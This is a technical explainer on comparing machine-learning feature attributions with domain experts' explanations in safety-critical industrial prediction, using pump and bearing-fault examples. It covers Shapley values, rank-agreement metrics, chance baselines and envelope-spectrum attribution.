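# Do model attributions agree with domain experts' explanations? Evaluating explanation alignment in safety-critical industrial prediction

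## What a model's attribution and an expert's explanation each report

Factories and process plants use machine-learning models to predict which machines are about to fail. Suppose a model estimates a 60% risk that a pump will fail within a week, which triggers an alarm. Without any readings, its estimate would be 10%. A program attached to the model attributes 30 percentage points of the increase to the vibration reading and 20 to the bearing temperature. A maintenance engineer looks at the same two readings and also expects a failure, but for a slightly different reason. Vibration and heat have risen together, which she takes as a sign that the bearing is short of lubricant.

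Explanation alignment is the degree to which a model's attributions (the 30 points and the 20 points) match the reasons domain experts give for the same prediction. One could argue that they match for this pump because the program and the engineer identify the same two readings, or that they don't because the engineer's reason is the combination of those readings, which the program's output does not include.

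### How an attribution divides up a prediction

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to a model's prediction, and the method that computes the scores is called an explainer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of explainers. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the pump's readings and the payoff is the predicted risk.

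Calculating the Shapley values by hand requires the predicted risk for every combination of known and unknown readings. For example, the predicted risk might be 10% with neither reading known, 30% with vibration alone, 20% with temperature alone and 60% with both. If vibration is added first, it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, a gain of 20 points, and temperature then raises it from 30% to 60%, a gain of 30. If temperature is added first, it raises the risk by 10 points and vibration then raises it by 40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value is the average of the two gains: (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points for vibration and (30 + 10)/2 = 20 for temperature. These add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%.

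The same recipe works for any number of inputs. Write $M$ for that number and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The score of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is just the share of all orderings in which the inputs in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. (With two readings it is always one half.) Two readings need four values of $v$. Twenty readings need more than a million, which is why SHAP methods usually estimate the scores.

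Lundberg and Lee justify this rule with three properties that one might want. The scores and the starting value should add up to the prediction, a missing input should get zero, and an input's score should not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They show that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per input, only the Shapley value has all three properties.

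None of this rescues the engineer's reason. Taken separately, the two readings raise the risk by 20 and 10 points, which would bring it to 40%. The other 20 points appear only when both readings are in. The Shapley value gives half of them to vibration and half to temperature, and after that nobody can see that they were ever a joint effect. A model with no joint effect at all can produce identical scores:

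| | Model with a joint effect | Model without one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, neither reading known | 10% | 10% |
| Risk, vibration alone | 30% | 40% |
| Risk, temperature alone | 20% | 30% |
| Risk, both known | 60% | 60% |
| Score for vibration | 30 points | 30 points |
| Score for temperature | 20 points | 20 points |

The left-hand model treats the pump roughly as the engineer does, while the right-hand model only adds up two warnings. The engineer could not tell from the attributions which model her plant had bought.

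Calculating the risk with "vibration alone" also involves a choice. The model needs both readings to run, so when temperature is treated as unknown, the model's output has to be averaged over possible temperatures. These can come from all pumps, including cool ones that hardly ever vibrate like this, or only from pumps that vibrate as much as this one, most of which are hot. As Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two averages are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent, and a pump's readings are not. Suppose that averaging over similar pumps instead of all pumps raises the risk with vibration alone from 30% to 50%, and the risk with temperature alone from 20% to 30%. Vibration now gets 35 points and temperature 15, for the same pump and the same model. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the average over similar cases, then offer independence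 as an assumption that makes the computation easier, which amounts to averaging over all cases. A prediction's SHAP values therefore depend on which average is used, and a study's result is incomplete if it doesn't say which one it used.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another common explainer. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. It reports the linear model's weights as the attributions. LIME can score the pump's readings differently from SHAP.

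The scores so far concern one alarm, but engineers also see rankings of inputs for a whole model. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) describes the usual method for a model of failures in heavy Scania trucks, which is to collect the absolute SHAP values of each input over all samples and sort the inputs by them. Because the values are absolute, the ranking shows that temperature matters but not whether heat raises or lowers the risk. Rare but decisive signs also rank low. For example, NREL, a US energy laboratory, notes in its advice on pump maintenance that oil analysis can detect bearing problems from metal particles. If a particle count adds 40 points to the risk of one pump in a hundred and nothing to the others, it averages 0.4 points. Any reading that shifts every prediction by 2 points ranks above it, even though the particles fully explain that one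 pump's added risk. An engineer's reasons for a particular alarm should therefore be compared with the attributions for that alarm, and her general view of what makes pumps fail should be compared with the ranking.

### What the expert is talking about

The engineer's remark about lubricant is a claim about a bearing. Someone can check it by opening the housing, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the model. An attribution is a claim about the function the model uses to turn readings into a risk. Checking it means changing the readings and running the model again, which doesn't require a pump.

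Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations, and that the results become causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy. An attribution of thirty points to vibration therefore does not mean that vibration causes thirty points' worth of failure, though this is easy to forget because the numbers look physical. For example, a technician who slips a rubber pad under the vibration sensor will lower the predicted risk without improving the bearing.

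An expert's explanation can describe the equipment ("The bearing is dry") or her own judgement ("The heat is what made me suspicious"), and she may be wrong about what made her suspicious. In interviews that Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) report in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), a certification expert with a background in neuroscience argued that people can justify an intuitive decision afterwards, but that the justification is not identical to their actual motives. The engineer's insistence on vibration and heat together may be such a justification. The trade magazine Pumps & Systems lists higher vibration, noisier running and a hotter bearing housing as common warnings of bearing trouble, but does not require them to occur together. The engineer may know something that the magazine leaves out, or she may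 be justifying a hunch after the fact.

Studies that compare people with models often ask people to argue for the correct answer. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual* (2020), which concerns language models, asks annotators to explain why the correct label is correct and compares their explanations with the parts of the text that the model used. When the model has given a different label, the annotator's explanation and the model's attribution concern different answers.

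Sometimes the expert's explanation is less detailed than that. *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning* (2025) finds that processing temperature has the most influence on a model of milling-machine failures and says that this "aligns with engineering intuition" because excessive heat is often a sign of component stress or poor cooling. That is true, but it is general enough to suit almost any failure model that gives weight to heat. The same analysis also finds a strong contribution from an input that records heat-dissipation faults, and takes this as confirmation that such faults are associated with failure. If that input records a fault already under way, the model is partly using the outcome it is supposed to predict, yet an engineer would find the attribution just as sensible.

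### Faithfulness, plausibility and alignment

An attribution can be wrong about the model and still sound right to an engineer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports what the model actually used, from plausibility, which is whether it looks reasonable to a person regardless of what the model did. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would see no reason to question it.

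Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot spot an unfaithful attribution, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer.

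One can test an attribution by erasing some of the model's inputs and observing its prediction. Erasing the inputs with the highest scores should change the prediction, while erasing those with the lowest scores should not. Such tests rest on different assumptions and may give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

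Explanation alignment can be classed as a form of plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble the ones people have marked, and agreement with an expert would be a measurement of this kind. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a third category, separate from faithfulness and plausibility, in *T-FIX*, a benchmark for the written explanations of language models in medicine, psychology and cosmology. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An experienced clinician relies on signs such as advanced age and a raised temperature and gives less weight to the patient's demeanour. If a model relied on demeanour alone, its explanation could be faithful and seem reasonable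 to an average observer, but the clinician would still reject it.

The third category seems useful for pumps too. An engineer might accept a list that puts motor current first, although she would never have ranked it first herself. Her acceptance makes the list plausible, but alignment depends on whether it matches the list she would have made.

Alignment depends on faithfulness in one respect. If the attribution misrepresents the model, an engineer who agrees with it is agreeing with the explainer's output, and her agreement is not evidence about the model.

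Researchers use "aligned" in different senses when they describe explanations. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, use "explanation alignment" for the agreement between model and human explanations, averaged over many decisions, and computed it for nearly 200 image classifiers. The term works equally well for a single alarm. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call an explanation aligned if the network builds its prediction directly from it, as a linear model adds up weighted inputs. This definition does not involve experts, and an explanation can meet it without agreeing with an expert's. One of their networks classified images of simple shapes with high accuracy using such built-in scores, but the scores picked out the relevant parts of the image at close to chance level. They use "meaningful" for the quality this network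 lacked, which is much closer to agreement with experts.

### Right and wrong predictions, shared and unshared reasons

Predictions can be right or wrong, and the model's reasons can agree or disagree with the expert's, so there are four combinations. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, gave names to all of them. They took images and beer reviews in which people had marked the relevant parts, measured how far the marks overlapped with the parts that mattered most to a model, and sorted the cases. They found eight recurring patterns, of which four are the plain combinations:

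| | Reasons agree | Reasons disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | "Human Aligned": the model probably uses the signs that experts use | "Sufficient Context": the model has a shortcut, or a real sign that the expert left out |
| **Prediction wrong** | "Confuser": the case is hard, or the recorded outcome is doubtful | "Distractor": the model gives weight to something beside the point |

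A correct prediction made for reasons the expert does not share causes the most trouble in practice, because accuracy figures cannot reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out messages. For one of those messages, LIME showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

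Bang and colleagues built such a case deliberately. They added a small coloured square to images of handwritten digits, then trained one model on images where the colour gave away the digit and another on images where the colours were random. On test images where the colour gave away the digit, the models scored 99.6% and 98.1%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the model that relied on colour. The pixel that mattered most fell on the digit in only 4.8% of cases for that model, against 69.9% for the other. When the colours in the test images were randomised, the first model's accuracy dropped to 46.1%. The human explanation in this comparison was only the outline of the digit, and real machines do not come with an outline of the relevant evidence. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a mismatch between a model's attribution and a human explanation can expose an input that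 predicts the outcome without causing it.

But a disagreement can also mean that the expert has something to learn. Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour reviewing the output of a melanoma model with a dermatologist. In some images, the model had classified a mole as benign because of artefacts in the photograph, which in that dataset occurred only with benign moles. After seeing how often the model relied on surrounding skin or artefacts, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." In other images, the model had used both the mole and the skin around it. The dermatologist found these intriguing because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the model had detected changes too subtle for doctors to see. The attribution alone does not show whether a disagreement comes from a flaw in the model or from something the expert has yet to learn.

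When a prediction is marked wrong but the model's attribution matches the expert's explanation, the records are often at fault. For example, one model was marked wrong for predicting "motor scooter" for a photograph labeled "moped". Similarly, if an engineer greases a pump's bearing the day after an alarm and the pump keeps running, the database records a false alarm. The model and the engineer are then both counted as wrong, even though they caught the problem in time to prevent a failure.

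When a model's prediction is wrong and its attribution differs from the expert's explanation, the attribution shows where to look for the cause of the error. One model labelled a photograph of a moped "church" because there was a church in the background. Similarly, a pump model might wrongly predict a failure because the readings jumped after somebody replaced a sensor.

Agreement between the model's attribution and the expert's explanation on a correct prediction is the most reassuring result, but it justifies only limited confidence. It covers the cases that somebody checked, and the next pump may be unlike them. More accurate models also do not always agree more with experts.

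### Why safety-critical industries want the comparison

When the alarm goes off, nobody knows yet which row of that table the pump belongs in. The engineer can compare reasons now, but if she waits for the outcome she may lose the pump. A company deciding whether to install the model has a similar problem, because it has few recorded failures to test the model on. It can also compare reasons in advance.

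Safety standards have begun to address whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data or on artefacts. Fresz and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that recommends analysing this. Between January and March 2024 they interviewed 15 people in the German-speaking countries who knew both explainability and certification, the process by which an independent body confirms that a product meets a standard. The interviewees had found explainability methods useful for catching errors in models, for checking during development whether a model was plausible, and for conversations between AI developers and domain experts. All of them thought explainability important, as might be expected of people chosen for their knowledge of it.

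They expected much less from explainability in certification. Some thought its influence would be minor, either because performance thresholds already suffice or because explanations of complex systems cannot be robust enough. Others, mostly people who had used the methods successfully, wanted to include them, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still in charge. Almost nobody believed that explainability can truly be measured, at least not without user studies. Several complained of methods that give different results on a second run. Projects had also failed because the domain experts had no time to work with the explanations.

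The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and discussed explainability in general, so comparison with domain experts came up mainly as a plausibility check by developers. The interviewees' doubts still apply to that comparison, because a standard cannot set a threshold for an engineer's agreement with a list of attributions until someone decides how to score it.

Several interviewees wanted regulators to define how much transparency is enough, for instance under the EU's AI Act, which requires appropriate transparency but doesn't specify how to measure it. The new dates for the Act's duties on high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

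Two of the interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence is correct. That assumption may not hold for attributions. A dishonest manufacturer can produce almost any explanation it likes, and even an honest one can submit an unfaithful explanation without knowing it. Fresz and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer or the certifier should be responsible for an attribution's correctness. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee it at present, and certifiers would have to learn how explainers work.

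## How agreement between the two is scored

Suppose the pump has eight sensors. After an alarm, the engineer ranks them by how much she relied on each one, from sensor 1 (most) to sensor 8 (least). The explainer ranks the same sensors by the size of their attributions and gets 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7. Common formulas give agreement scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.71 or 0.86 for these two rankings.

### The top of the list

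Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important inputs that the lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|E_k \cap M_k|}{k}$$

where $E_k$ is the expert's top $k$ and $M_k$ is the model's. For $k = 3$, the engineer's {1, 2, 3} and the model's {1, 3, 5} share two sensors, so the overlap is 2/3.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two explainers. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. The interviews led to six scores, including top-k overlap, all of which work equally well when an engineer supplies one of the lists.

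The Jaccard index divides the number of shared inputs by the number of inputs on either list, $|E_k \cap M_k| / |E_k \cup M_k|$. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5. When both lists have the same length, the index adds no information to the top-k overlap. A top-3 overlap of 2/3 always gives a Jaccard index of 0.5, so a study that reports an overlap of 0.67 and one that reports a Jaccard index of 0.50 may have found the same agreement.

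A single score is not enough when the engineer and the explainer select different numbers of sensors. Boggust and colleagues add two scores. The first is the share of the expert's inputs that the model also used, and the second is the share of the model's inputs that the expert also marked. If the engineer marks three sensors and the explainer flags those three plus two others, the first score is 100% and the second is 60%.

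The overlap depends heavily on the choice of $k$. In the example, it is 100% for $k = 1$, 50% for $k = 2$, 67% for $k = 3$, 75% for $k = 4$ and 100% for $k = 5$. Anyone who picks $k$ after seeing the lists can therefore report agreement as low as 50% or as high as 100%.

Overlap also treats every miss alike. Sensor 5 might be a second accelerometer on the same bearing as sensor 2, in which case the engineer and the model arguably have the same evidence in mind, but it still counts as a miss. (All the scores in this section have that problem unless someone groups the sensors first.)

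### The whole order

Kendall's rank correlation goes through every pair of inputs and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in opposite orders and $n$ inputs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Eight sensors make 28 pairs. The lists order four of them differently (2 and 3, 2 and 5, 4 and 5, 7 and 8), so $\tau = (24 - 4)/28 = 0.71$. Krishna and colleagues also use the share of pairs in the same order, which is 24/28, or 0.86.

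Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $d_i$ between an input's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Sensors 2 and 5 are each two places off, and four other sensors are each one place off. The squared differences add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/504 = 0.86$. One sensor far out of place lowers $\rho$ more than several slightly out of place, because the differences are squared.

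Both formulas need a complete ranking, which an engineer may not have. She might rank her top three sensors and say the rest don't matter, leaving sensors 4 to 8 tied. That orders 18 of the 28 pairs, and the model's ranking reverses two of those. The score now depends on how the formula handles ties. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) gives a version of Kendall's formula in which tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so the score drops to (16 − 2)/28 = 0.50. A common correction, tau-b, divides by $\sqrt{18 \times 28}$ instead and gives 0.62. Dividing by the 18 pairs she did order gives 0.78.

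The model's list can have near-ties too. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) treats inputs as tied when their scores differ by at most 1% of the explainer's full range. Even with this rule, two ways of estimating the same Shapley values often agreed perfectly on the top inputs but disagreed further down. The order of the lowest-ranked inputs may be mostly estimation error, yet a rank correlation gives it as much weight as the order at the top.

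Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give a severe example of this problem. Two explainers score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both score "great" highest (1.00 and 0.80) and give the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43, although both explainers attribute the prediction to the same word. The Pearson correlation of the scores is 0.99, and Jukić and colleagues recommend using it instead. They also found that Pearson gave consistently higher agreement than Kendall on real data. This is weaker support for Pearson than it seems, because Kendall's tau is usually lower than other correlations for the same data, as it is compared with Spearman's in the sensor example.

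Another remedy is to keep the ranks but give the top more weight. Rank-biased overlap computes the overlap at depth 1, depth 2 and so on, then averages these with less and less weight on the deeper ones. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports it beside Spearman and Kendall. To see what it adds, take a second model that orders the sensors 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, and let each depth count half as much as the one before:

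| Score | Order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7 | Order 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard index, top 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Kendall | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The second model matches or beats the first on four of the five scores, but the engineer ranked its top sensor fourth. The last row matters most if a technician has time to inspect only one thing.

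### Signs and sizes

An attribution can be negative, meaning that the reading lowered the predicted risk. Suppose sensor 1 measures bearing temperature and the engineer thinks heat makes a failure more likely. The model, however, has learned to predict lower risk for hot pumps, perhaps because crews had already serviced the hot ones in the training data. The attribution for the most important sensor is then negative, while the engineer would expect it to be positive. But studies usually choose the top $k$ by magnitude, so the overlap is still 2/3, and Kendall's tau is still 0.71 if the ranking also uses magnitudes.

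Krishna and colleagues' sign agreement counts a shared input only if its direction matches too:

$$\frac{|\{i \in E_k \cap M_k : \text{sign}_E(i) = \text{sign}_M(i)\}|}{k}$$

With sensor 1 reversed, the score falls from 2/3 to 1/3. A stricter version also requires the same position on both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with identical magnitudes where the Spearman correlation is 1.00 and the Pearson correlation is −0.83. The Spearman correlation is perfect because the paper ranks by magnitude, which discards the signs.

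One can also rank the inputs by signed value, from the one that raises the risk most to the one that lowers it most, which puts the inputs with large effects at both ends. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, therefore used a signed rank correlation with extra weight on the top and bottom ranks. They described average correlations above 0.20 as strong agreement, though many readers would call correlations of that size weak.

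Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves. For the expert's scores $e_i$ and the model's $m_i$, it is

$$\cos(e, m) = \frac{\sum_i e_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

For this the engineer has to give weights as well as ranks. Suppose the predicted risk has risen by 50 points, as before, and she divides them among the sensors:

| Sensor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
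| Engineer's points | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's attribution | 20 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity is 0.92, but an explainer that gave every sensor the same score would reach 0.78, since any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction. Pearson's correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average first, and gives 0.82. However, *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out that Pearson's correlation becomes unstable when the scores are nearly equal.

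The engineer's points and the model's may also not be in the same unit. In Krishna and colleagues' study, 24 of 25 data scientists said that even the values from two explanation methods are not directly comparable.

If the expert only marks inputs, one can still use the sizes of the model's attributions. The share of total attribution that falls on the marked set $G$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in G} |m_i|}{\sum_i |m_i|}$$

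The engineer's top three sensors receive 20 + 5 + 10 of the 50 points, or 70%. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced this share as "relevance mass accuracy" for images in which they knew which objects mattered. They objected that the Jaccard index favours attributions covering the whole object, when a model may need only part of it. However, a model relying on sensor 1 alone would score 100% on their measure, although the engineer marked three sensors.

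### What chance would produce

There are 56 ways to pick three sensors out of eight. One of these matches all three of the engineer's sensors, and 15 match two. A random list therefore equals or beats the model's 67% overlap in 16 cases out of 56, or 29%. The average random overlap is $k/n$, here 37.5%, so 67% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

Kuncheva's index corrects for this. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it for two lists of length $k$ that share $o$ of $n$ inputs:

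$$\frac{on - k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

A random list scores 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1. The example scores (16 − 9)/15 = 0.47, so the model's agreement is slightly less than halfway between chance and full agreement. Fleiss' kappa makes a similar correction for chance across several lists at once, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) applies it to the top-k lists of several models.

A permutation test works for any agreement score. It shuffles the model's attributions among the sensors many times, recomputes the agreement each time, and counts how often a shuffled list does at least as well as the real one. With eight sensors, one can check all 40,320 orders, and only 285 of them (0.7%) reach a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Only 2 of the 56 possible sets of three sensors (3.6%) reach the 70% share of attribution. Chance could hardly explain the agreement in order, but it could easily explain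 the top-3 overlap between the same two lists, because a small overlap between short lists carries very little information.

A random-attribution baseline is simpler. The researcher gives the inputs random scores and reports the resulting agreement beside the real one. Schwarzschild and colleagues did something similar when they added meaningless inputs to a dataset on electricity. LIME put at least one of these among its top five in 11.8% of cases on average, far better than random scores, which would do so in over 98%.

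Different scores are hard to compare without a chance baseline. Krishna and colleagues report that explainers agreed somewhat better on top-k overlap and on the order of pairs than on their other four scores. They used $k = 5$, and one of their datasets had only seven inputs. Two lists of five must then share at least three inputs, so the overlap can't fall below 60%, and it would average 71% by chance. Half of all pairs would also be in the same order by chance, while the average rank correlation would be zero. These different chance levels probably explain some of the difference they saw.

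The size of the marked area has the same effect. Bang and colleagues checked whether the pixel most important to each of three smile detectors fell on the mouth. It did in 84% of cases for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third. For skin, which covers most of the face, the figure was above 99% for all three.

Agreement can be higher than with random scores even if it doesn't reflect the particular alarm. Vibration generally matters for pumps, so an engineer and a reasonably good model would both list it, and their lists would overlap even if neither was based on the alarm in question. A stricter test compares the engineer's reasons for one alarm with the model's attributions for another. If agreement barely drops, it comes from general patterns like this and is weak evidence of agreement about individual alarms.

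### From one alarm to many

Most studies score each case and then take the average,

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j$$

where $A_j$ is the agreement on case $j$. The alternative is to average the attributions first and compare a single overall ranking with the expert's. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) considers both orders of work for image regions and ranks each case first, because the result is then less sensitive to unusual raw scores.

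Comparisons with experts give a stronger reason to score each alarm separately. If the engineer blames the seal for every odd-numbered alarm and the bearing for every even-numbered one, and the model does the reverse, their reasons look identical when averaged over all the alarms, even though they disagree on every one.

Averaging over many alarms also helps rule out chance agreement. An overlap of 2/3 on one alarm could be luck, but the same average over twenty independent alarms would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the engineer and the model each repeat one list for every alarm, the alarms aren't independent, and twenty provide no more evidence than one.

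Disagreements between scores may matter less when a study averages over many cases. Across 195 image classifiers, Bang and colleagues found that the Jaccard index and a check of the single most important pixel ranked the models almost identically (Spearman correlation of 0.90). The choice of explainer mattered more, with average Jaccard scores ranging from 0 to 0.2 for one explainer and from 0.1 to 0.6 for another. It therefore makes little sense to compare averages from different explainers.

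An average agreement score needs an error margin, but the margin can leave out the main source of error. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski et al., 2026), two experts marked the relevant stretches of 20 heart recordings without seeing the model's output. Agreement was scored with the Dice coefficient, which equals top-k overlap when both sides mark the same amount. Attributions mapped onto a 3D view of the heart scored 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.62 from resampling the cases, against 0.47 for the standard recording. But the researchers chose the explainer, the treatment of signs and the cut-off that gave the best Dice score on those same cases, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. They also report no chance level, which matters because highlighting every recording in full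 would also score 0.56 if the experts had marked 39% of each one.

Correct and incorrect predictions need separate averages, because very different models can have the same overall average. For example, two models might each raise 100 alarms, 80 of them justified, and both have an average agreement of 0.60 with the engineer. The first scores 0.70 on justified alarms and 0.20 on false ones, so she can treat a strange explanation as a sign that the alarm may be false. The second scores 0.55 on justified alarms and 0.80 on false ones, so she would be better off without its explanations, which are most convincing when the model is wrong.

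Dobiczek and colleagues reported the two groups separately and found something like the second pattern. In the 3D view, agreement with the experts' marks was 0.50 when the model's diagnosis matched and 0.57 when it didn't. They suggest that the model can locate the relevant part of the heartbeat even when its classification is wrong. With 20 cases, the gap could be noise. They also oriented every attribution towards the correct diagnosis, so when the model was wrong, the score measured evidence for a diagnosis it had rejected rather than its reasons for the one it gave.

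## Bearing faults: a model checked against the frequencies engineers look for

Rolling bearings are unusually well suited to testing explanation alignment, because experts identify one common kind of damage by a frequency that anyone can calculate. A bearing has balls rolling between an outer ring, which usually stays still, and an inner ring, which turns with the shaft. If the outer ring has a crack, each ball knocks against the crack as it passes, and the rate of the knocks depends only on the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed.

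### The rate of the knocks

Engineers call this rate the BPFO (ball pass frequency, outer ring). For $n$ balls of diameter $d$ and a shaft that turns $f_r$ times a second,

$$\text{BPFO} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

where $D$ is the pitch diameter, meaning the diameter of the circle along which the balls' centres travel, and $\alpha$ is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. With nine balls, 30 turns a second, a ball-to-pitch ratio of 0.2 and a contact angle of zero, the BPFO is 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 Hz.

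The formula follows from how the balls move. They roll between a turning inner ring and a fixed outer one, so they circle the bearing at somewhat less than half the shaft's speed, here 12 times a second when the shaft turns 30 times. The nine balls therefore pass a crack in the outer ring 9 × 12 = 108 times a second. A crack in the inner ring turns with the shaft and overtakes each ball 30 − 12 = 18 times a second, so its rate is 9 × 18 = 162 Hz.

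Each knock makes the machine ring at its natural frequency, which may be 3,000 Hz, and the ringing dies away before the next knock. A plain frequency spectrum of the vibration mainly shows the 3,000 Hz. It doesn't show 108 Hz clearly, because that is the rate at which the ringing swells and fades. Engineers therefore trace the outline of the ringing, called the envelope, and compute its spectrum. In this envelope spectrum, a cracked outer ring produces peaks at 108 Hz and its multiples, 216, 324 and so on. A healthy bearing has no obvious peaks at the fault frequencies, according to *HUST bearing* (2023), which describes a public collection of recordings.

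The peaks move when the shaft changes speed. At 15 turns a second, the same crack produces a peak at 54 Hz. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) divides every frequency by the shaft speed, which keeps the peak at 3.6 knocks per turn.

### Moving the attributions into the envelope spectrum

Neural networks for bearing faults often take the raw vibration signal as input. An explainer then scores every sample in the recording, but engineers can't directly compare those scores with the fault frequencies they look for. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) presents a way to score the frequencies of the envelope spectrum instead, without retraining the network.

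Their method starts by splitting the signal into two parts:

$$x(t) = e(t)\cos\theta(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the envelope and $\theta(t)$ is the phase, which is the ringing's position in its cycle at each moment. The Hilbert transform gives both. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ then turns the envelope into its spectrum $z$, and the phase is kept separately as a "residual". No information is lost, because turning $z$ back into the envelope and multiplying by $\cos\theta(t)$ recovers the original signal.

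The next step is to attach this reverse conversion to the front of the trained network $f$:

$$\tilde{f}(z;\theta) = f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\cos\theta\big)$$

The extended network takes an envelope spectrum and makes exactly the prediction that the original makes for the matching waveform. An explainer run on the extended network therefore scores each frequency separately, such as 108 Hz and 112 Hz. With the phase fixed, the conversion from spectrum to waveform is linear and works like one extra layer, so any explainer for neural networks can be used on the extended network.

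*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) applies the same technique beyond bearings, to the ordinary frequency spectrum of signals such as sound and heart recordings. *FreqRISE* (2024) also identifies the frequencies that influence a prediction, but does so by hiding some frequencies, converting the rest back into a waveform and observing how the prediction changes.

### The two scores

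Let $I$ be the set of frequencies that an engineer would inspect, and $\phi_i$ the attribution of frequency $i$. Decker and colleagues' first score, the Informative Attribution Share (IAS), is the share of all attribution that falls in $I$, the same measure that Arras and colleagues used for images. It can be low merely because $I$ contains few frequencies and the explainer gives a little attribution to each of the thousands of others. The second score, the Informative Signal-to-Noise Ratio (ISNR), reduces the weight of this background by squaring the attributions:

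$$\text{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\phi_i^2}$$

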